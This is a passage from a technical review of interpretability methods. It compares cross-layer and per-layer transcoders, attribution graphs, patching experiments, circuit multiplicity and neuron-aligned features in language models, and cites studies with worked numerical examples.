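In the Copenhagen example from *Circuit Tracing*, the CLT replaced a long chain of features with features in layer 1. The chain did more than repeat the same information. Ameisen and colleagues report that in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show these interactions.

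The shorter paths in CLT graphs (2.3 steps on average, against 3.7) are easier to follow and less likely to include a missing feature that stops researchers from tracing them further back. But if the original network also has this exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark, the CLT graph omits a real part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call the example unfaithful only in that case.

If CLTs tend to take shortcuts, their active features should be concentrated in early layers, where they can write to all later layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained their layers jointly for a fair comparison.

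They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the most likely token built up roughly evenly over the layers. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is weaker, because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams and may differ in other ways.

The concentration of active features in early layers also varies between CLTs. In the one that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, the middle layers had more active features than average. Even a strong concentration does not prove that a CLT has skipped steps, since many early features may stay relevant throughout the network.

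Shabalin and Piotrowski offer indirect support. For each feature in two open CLTs, they measured the share of the decoder's total squared length that goes to later layers. A feature with a decoder vector of length 1 for its own layer and one of length 2 for a later layer would score 4/5, or 80%. The larger this share, the less a feature tended to resemble any neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. But a feature can be real without resembling any single neuron, because a network may spread it over many neurons.

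### Opposite explanations of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, a standard text included with much open-source software, allows users to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell" after the preceding words. Lange and colleagues used two kinds of transcoder to investigate whether the network had only memorised this text or also used its general knowledge of grammar, and the two kinds led to opposite conclusions.

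In the per-layer graph, two groups of features in late layers together raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. On this account, the network uses its general grammar, and a small memorised part adjusts the result.

The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that activates on the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are almost always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. In this account, the network looks up a memorised text and doesn't use its general grammar.

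Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features on other texts. The features activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered the features negatively, the network predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention led to words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

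These tests show that the features respond to something general and can influence the form of a verb, but not that the network uses them to complete the MIT licence. Pushing the activations strongly in some direction can change an answer even if the network normally reaches it in another way, as the parasite features described earlier illustrate. Lange and colleagues accept that the network may use a lookup table here and that the per-layer transcoders may have introduced intermediate structure that the network lacks.

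Olah's toy model makes the case even harder to judge. Repeated text like the licence could make a transcoder memorise something the network had not, but the network has probably seen the licence many times too. Lange has also mentioned that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which the team had expected to be the easiest, and that the team could not yet explain why. This failure is a reason to be cautious about the CLT graph, but it does not confirm the other graph.

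### Circuits made from the network's own parts

A researcher might try to avoid these problems by not training a replacement. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then searched for a small set of the network's own components that could do a particular task. The search selects the set that performs best when everything else is removed. The resulting circuits are often easy to interpret.

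A replication confirmed much of this but found that the circuits could differ from the network's original computation. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" for a female name and "he" for a male one. A circuit of about ten components was enough. Another version of the task made "when" the correct answer for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 components. A circuit's success on a task therefore does not show that the network had a mechanism for that task before the search began.

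The circuit for the real pronoun task also worked differently from the full network. An attention head at the end of the sentence attended strongly to the name in the full network, but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit still got the right answer because its remaining components were active almost only on names, so the other words contributed very little.

Another task involved two names. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The search used only sentences in which one name was male and the other female, so two rules could work:

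| Names | Match the first name | Choose the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Rita, Peter | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | her |

The full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The replication ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the sentences used in the search. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The same method, applied to the same network, therefore produced circuits that generalise in opposite ways.

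Attribution graphs may be less prone to this problem, because researchers do not prune them by searching for the set of nodes that gives the best answers. But the example shows that even a circuit made entirely of the network's own parts can use a different mechanism from the full network's, because removing some parts changes what the others do.

### Whether unfaithfulness matters when the predictions are right

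One critic of the Boolean example cares about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. This would be a useful test. For $a = 3$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, the original network computes $e = 3$ and therefore $i = 2$, a positive output even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. We have no reason to expect a lookup table that has learned only the 16 ordinary inputs to make the same mistake.

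Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but thinks faithfulness requires more. Two networks might both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, yet an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. A related objection is that a single-layer network could also compute the Boolean function. Lange replies that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task.

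The critic's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a network will do on new inputs. Much of the concern about memorisation is also about new inputs, because a network that looks up its answers may fail on an unfamiliar problem. The pruned circuits for the two-name task fail this standard because they make wrong predictions about ordinary sentences.

The standard is too narrow for someone who wants to change the network, for the same reason as with the two sorting programs. Repeated addition computes 12 × 3 by going through 12, 24 and 36, so changing the 24 to 25 makes the answer 37. The school method adds 6 and 30, so it has no 24 to change.

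## What perturbation experiments can and cannot establish

Changing the 24 to 25 distinguishes two ways of multiplying that give the same product. Researchers test attribution graphs similarly, by changing a feature's contribution inside the original network, running the rest of the network, and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. These experiments are the main evidence that can move a graph from how-possibly towards how-actually. A local replacement model matches the network's unperturbed activations by construction, so those activations cannot count for or against it, but the two models can produce different results once someone changes an activation.

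### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers, so researchers have to decide in which of them to change it. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a method they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation.
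3. In each layer of the range, they replace the MLP output $y^\ell$ with the recorded value plus the change in what the feature writes there:

$$\tilde y^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

4. They let the original MLPs after the range respond normally, but keep the attention patterns at their recorded values.
5. They measure how the later features and the output logits change.

A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it.

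Constrained patching does not recompute the MLPs inside the patched range, because doing so could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the MLP outputs of layers 1 and 2, but the MLP in layer 2 outputs its 3 only because it receives 3 from layer 1. If researchers subtracted 3 in layer 1 and recomputed layer 2, its MLP would output 0, and subtracting another 3 would give −3. Constrained patching instead subtracts 3 from each recorded output, which leaves 0 in both layers.

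Extending the range to later layers includes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer layers that can respond. In the acronym graph, for example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layers 13 and beyond, such as "say _A" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing these features to level off before the range reached layer 13 and to shrink if the range extended further.

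Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range. If a change in layer 1 alters two features in layer 2, their new activations affect layer 3, and so on until the end of the range. This method includes more of the feature's effects, but the transcoder calculates those inside the range, so they are not independent evidence about the original MLPs. Errors can also build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

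### Results on single prompts

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time and measured the total activation of the others. The results mostly followed the graph:

| Supernode changed | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | −1 | "say D_" and "say DA_" become weaker |
| "Analytics" | −1 | "say _A" and "say DA_" become weaker |
| "say _A" | −1 | Only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit |
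| "say _A" | −5 | A noticeable effect on the "DAG" logit |

They attribute the weak result for "say _A" partly to its having only one feature, while "say D_" has six. The "say _A" feature also affects the logit only indirectly, through "say DA_".

An experiment is more convincing when the graph also correctly predicts what stays the same. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit pathway weakened but the size pathways stayed mostly intact, and the network answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

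Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their activations on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This shows that the features can control which capital the network names. It is weaker evidence about how much the network normally relies on them, because the researchers made two large changes at once.

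### Predicting effects across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the network's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports tracing paths with several steps.

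They then compared the graph's influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first on the activation of the second. The Spearman correlation, which measures whether two rankings agree, was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no tendency to agree. The graphs therefore give useful information about which effects are larger, but this test has two limits:

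- **Size:** predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with real effects of 10, 11 and 100.
- **Direction:** the researchers used absolute values, so an edge that wrongly shows one feature strengthening another can still count as a success.

A more demanding test made corresponding changes in the local replacement model and the original network, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. In two dimensions, a real change of (5, 0) and a predicted change of (4, 3) would give exactly these values:

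$$\frac{5\times4+0\times3}{5\times5}=0.8, \qquad \frac{(5-4)^2+(0-3)^2}{5^2}=0.4.$$

The prediction has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the real change.

The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible, because the original network rescales its activations after a change and the local model does not. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error than CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors then grew slightly faster.

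These results support short-range claims more than long-range ones. Counting steps in a graph is not enough to distinguish the two, because one edge in a CLT graph can span many layers.

### Why a test can be too easy to pass

The simplest prediction in a graph is the direct effect of a source feature on its target. To test it, researchers change the network's activations along the source's decoder vector and read the result with the target's encoder vector. The edge weight is computed from the same two vectors, so with attention frozen the test is almost certain to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues call these effects "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the intervention's range of layers ends at the target's own layer, success is guaranteed, whether or not the network uses either feature.

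The informative effects are therefore the ones further downstream. Suppose that in a graph A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a logit. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, but C and the logit fall as predicted only if the original MLPs respond in the right way. Even then, A might affect C by a route that bypasses B, so researchers also have to suppress B on its own to check the middle step.

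Tests that change only the replacement's own features can miss its mistakes, as with the CLT that turned a two-step Boolean calculation into a lookup table. Removing its active feature in the first layer sets $e$ and $h$ to 0, which changes the original network's answer to false, as the CLT predicts. The mistake appears only when someone changes $e$ alone, and the CLT has no feature for $e$.

Like the graphs, the experiments keep attention fixed. If suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend to a different word, neither the graph nor the experiment shows it. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the graph is accurate for prompts where the output depends heavily on attention, such as the multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

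Researchers also have considerable freedom to choose the layers and strengths. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues used the range of layers that reduced the logit most. If there were ten possible ranges, each with an independent 5% chance of producing a large effect by accident, the chance that at least one did so would be $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. Real ranges overlap, so the true figure would differ. A fair control would search the same ranges with a random direction and also keep the best result.

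A factor of −4 also gives a feature a value it cannot normally have, because JumpReLU never produces a negative activation. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such large factors because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, since a feature may share its role with others that the experiment leaves unchanged, but the effect at ordinary strength would also be weak if the feature mattered little. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), avoids artificial values by giving a component the activation it has on another prompt.

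Changing a whole supernode at once makes it hard to tell which of its features matter. If reversing the six "say D_" features lowers the logit, perhaps only two of them caused the drop. The experiment supports the claim that the group has a certain role, but not that every feature in it has that role.

A feature can be part of the normal mechanism even if removing it changes little, because networks often have backup components that take over when researchers remove the usual ones. Barez and colleagues note that this often makes it hard to strictly prove necessity or sufficiency.

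### How many explanations pass

Even a flawless experiment supports a graph only to the extent that it rules out alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two common strategies.

In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

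The algorithm-first strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could stand for its variables. A match counted as perfect only if it passed every interchange intervention, the test used in causal abstraction. With only two candidate algorithms, the search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

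These counts exaggerate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two working copies of a mechanism, in which case both explanations are partly right. The more serious result is that two different algorithms can both pass the interchange test.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because many candidates are equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that several explanations are acceptable if they all help people predict and control the network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations. The comparison is reassuring only if the rival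 explanations predict the same results for every intervention that matters, and two circuits that have passed the same tests may still differ on the next one.

### Evidence from language models

It is also possible that the problem occurs only in tiny networks. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. If the words A B C D appear early in a text and A B C appear again at the end, the next word should be D. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and used an automated method to find 75 circuits.

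The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this need not mean that the networks handle the words differently. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and the other way round. In all but the smallest network, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

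This result is partly reassuring, since circuits that look different need not represent rival mechanisms. It also means researchers should not present one circuit as the only mechanism for a task. The study compared connections between attention heads and MLP layers, so its result may not extend to graphs made of transcoder features.

The number of alternatives also seems to vary with the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of each group in three families of language model. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

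### Stricter tests

Many studies give a circuit a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the network's behaviour remains when researchers disable or replace everything outside the circuit. The version used by Mueller and colleagues is

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a difference between two logits, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If these three give differences of 5, 4 and 1, the circuit scores $(4-1)/(5-1)=0.75$.

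Such scores depend on how researchers run the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly minor choices about how to disable components also changed the scores considerably.

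A circuit with a higher score can be worse than one with a lower score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that automated searches had found, and tested them on new examples. In one set of pairs that the score had ranked wrongly, the higher-scoring circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on those examples.

Several recent proposals add checks. *MechRL* (2026) tests whether a circuit includes the components people had already identified, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The last check would also suit attribution graphs.

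Interventions on the rest of the network can also help. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits scored equally well on whether changing the circuit could restore or remove the right answer. Testing what the remaining components could do narrowed the candidates to one set of neurons, but several circuits that connected those neurons differently still had identical scores.

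### Two mechanisms that only some interventions can separate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to work through completely. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Consider two explanations of this network:

- **B alone:** the output copies B, and A has no effect.
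- **Either unit:** the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

The second explanation is correct. A faithfulness test cannot show this, because the network still gives the right answer when a researcher disables A and keeps only B. Both explanations therefore get a perfect score. The table shows what they predict for each experiment on a single unit:

| Input | Intervention | "B alone" predicts | "Either unit" predicts | Network's output |
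|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who only suppresses A sees no change and might conclude that the network does not use A. Both explanations predict this result, so repeating the experiment would not show which is right. Switching A on when the input is 0 distinguishes them, because the output changes to 1 and only "either unit" predicts that. Suppressing B when the input is 1 would also distinguish them.

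Choosing the simplest explanation would give the wrong answer here, since "B alone" mentions fewer units than the correct explanation. It also wouldn't decide between "B alone" and "A alone", which are equally simple and get the same faithfulness score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that when some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect fits but never enlarge it. We know which interventions to add in this network, but in a language model a backup route may work only on certain prompts, and researchers may not know which feature to switch on or where to look for its effect.

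## Do the features correspond to parts of the network?

We learn more about the original network from perturbing a transcoder feature if the feature corresponds to something in that network. The first clause of 3M requires this correspondence. An MLP layer's own units are its neurons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 openly available transcoders with these neurons. Many of the most active features were near copies of single neurons.

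### Making neurons comparable with features

Most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i\cdot x.$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. If $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = 3$, the activation is about 9, and if $u_i = -3$, it is about −9. Large positive and large negative activations come from different inputs and push the layer's output in opposite directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. The positive unit responds to inputs along the sum of the two weight vectors, and the negative unit to inputs along their difference. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units, each with one input direction and one output direction,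 like a transcoder feature.

Most neurons are at least slightly active on any token, while only a few transcoder features are. To make the two comparable, Shabalin and Piotrowski use top-k selection, which keeps only the strongest units on each token, usually 32 to 128 per layer, and sets the rest to zero.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both match the same unit, with cosine similarities above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance.

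### How common neuron features are

Neuron features make up a minority of every dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. At a threshold of 0.6, they accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through each network. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, they accounted for 14% to 59%, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

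Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs, but mainly in the later layers. Across nine transcoders, they made up 38% to 77% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers and 10% to 33% in the first third. A late feature that promotes "Austin" is therefore more likely to correspond to a single neuron than an early feature that responds to a word in the prompt.

Even a feature that closely matches a neuron is not an exact copy of it. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

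### What the other features contribute

Shabalin and Piotrowski next asked whether the remaining features describe anything the layer does. They used Jacobian alignment, which treats two Jacobians as long lists of numbers and takes their cosine similarity. For example, Olah's absolute-value layer has ones only on the diagonal of its 3 × 3 Jacobian, while the memorising transcoder has ones everywhere. Their alignment is

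$$\frac{3}{\sqrt3\times 3}\approx 0.58.$$

The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one for each active feature, and each matrix is the outer product of that feature's decoder and encoder vectors. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, while the other features had about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the network's own neurons aligned with the MLP at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

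This is good evidence that the other features capture little of how the layer responds to small changes, but weaker evidence that they correspond to nothing in the network. Olah's caveat about superposition also applies, so even a correct description of a feature could have low alignment.

Another test is whether a feature reappears when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random starting point. The results for the same layer depend heavily on the type of transcoder:

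| Transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the smaller TopK transcoder, which fixes the number of active features, most recurring features are neuron features. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, at least 54,000 of the 67,000 recurring features do not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are a serious exception to the paper's claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP. This matters for attribution graphs because Ameisen and colleagues also use JumpReLU.

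The starting point has a similar effect on the features' directions. After TopK training, the encoders of non-neuron features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while those of neuron features had moved almost completely away. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most features still in use had moved considerably, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized a TopK transcoder with the neurons' directions. The share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Very different encoders can therefore reach the same loss, so a good fit cannot show that one particular set of features is the right one.

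The study has other limits. The Jacobian describes only first-order effects, so it does not show what happens after a large intervention. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with per-layer transcoders and examined only two small cross-layer ones. All 13 transcoders belong to dense base models, but many leading open models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs.

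### Removing the features for addition

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B offers a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues had traced much of the network's ability to add to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in an existing transcoder that write into the same subspace. The decoders of 63 closely match one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 match less well. They then removed the contributions of different groups from the network:

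| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The features are clearly involved in how the network adds. Removing all 87 lowers accuracy by about 64 percentage points, compared with 19 for removing only the 63 close matches. The 24 weaker matches must therefore account for part of the drop, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone has no effect. Perhaps either group can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

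### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders have a lower reconstruction error than an MLP's strongest neurons, and they can also detect very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected each pair. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the chosen neurons.

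Classifiers that read the network's neurons could usually detect whether a pair was present, so the network still has information about these pairs. But the neurons respond more strongly to other things. The transcoder's advantage also depends on the training method. For Qwen 3 4B, one method gave 21.7% and another gave 2.6%.

Transcoders can sometimes separate the meanings of a mixed neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". A TopK transcoder has a feature that responds specifically to "red", and its decoder is roughly

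$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4,$$

where $n_1$ is the output direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, $n_2$ is that of the colour neuron, and the other two belong to weakly active neurons. This combination has a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. However, another transcoder for the same layer has a feature that mixes "red" and "transparent" just as the neuron does. A clean "red" feature makes the explanation easier to read, but the network may never compute "red" separately.

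### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are real parts, researchers could build circuits from them directly and avoid reconstruction errors. The usual objection is that such circuits would be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons almost completely reproduced the network's preference for the right verb. Replacing those neurons' activations with averages nearly eliminated the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features that performed equally well were no smaller.

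Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which required circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, then apply ReLU and rotate it back, we get (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, and researchers call these axes a privileged basis.

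Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the network's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the network name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

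The close resemblance to earlier transcoder graphs comes partly from choosing neurons with clear descriptions, and the simplified circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. But a neuron is a part of the network whatever its label, so the first clause is in doubt only because the label may be wrong. For a transcoder feature, we need evidence both that it corresponds to a part of the network and that its label is right.

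### Repeated runs and random networks

Work on sparse autoencoders gives further reason not to assume that an interpretable feature is a real part of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds. Some of the features that did not recur were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

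Features can also recur because of the training method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and *Aligned Training* (2026) increased agreement by aligning each feature's encoder with its decoder. A method that always imposes the same structure would produce stable features even if the network lacked that structure.

Nor does a failure to recur show that a feature is pure noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Features that almost never recurred individually still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. Suppose that one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

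$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

No direction from one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction from the other, so none counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7, but the two sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. However, the unstable features in GPT-2 had little effect on its predictions, so even a reproducible subspace may not affect a network's predictions much.

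Another control uses networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions whose weights they had randomised. In many cases, the features from both had similar automated interpretability scores, although the random networks had learned nothing. A random network can preserve structure already present in text, such as the recurrence of individual words.

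In the trained networks, features in later layers did respond to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random networks kept responding to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise found that a trained network scored only slightly better on automated interpretability, but clearly better on most tests of how well features captured known concepts. A clear label alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

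### Parts made from the network's weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's own weights instead of training a separate model of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more practical by using simpler pieces, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that work to small transformers. The pieces of a weight matrix $W$ satisfy

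$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where each piece reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder.

Any matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in countless ways, so the sum alone cannot show that the pieces are real parts of the network. The method also requires that the network need only a few pieces to process each input. In the version by Bushnaq and colleagues, the output must also stay nearly the same when researchers switch off the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, in any combination.

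This last requirement discourages memorisation. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, using one piece for each, and a decomposition adds a third piece that handles only the input (1, 1). The third piece alone gives the correct output, (1, 1). But if the first two pieces are also on, the output becomes (2, 2), so the decomposition fails the requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average. Making more pieces available hardly changed the number in use, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This suggests that the number of pieces in use depends more on the network than on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

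Because the pieces are part of the weights, researchers can remove them from the network itself. Given the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing two pieces from its later MLP layers reduced that probability to 4.6%.

The decomposition is still imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as needed, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the original model's loss after 8–12% of its training. When they searched for harmful ways to switch off supposedly unneeded pieces, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of these pieces therefore matter in certain combinations, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict.

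The method's compute requirements are another obstacle to using it on large models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces them by recovering only the pieces that process a chosen set of data.

### Whether a part has to be a neuron

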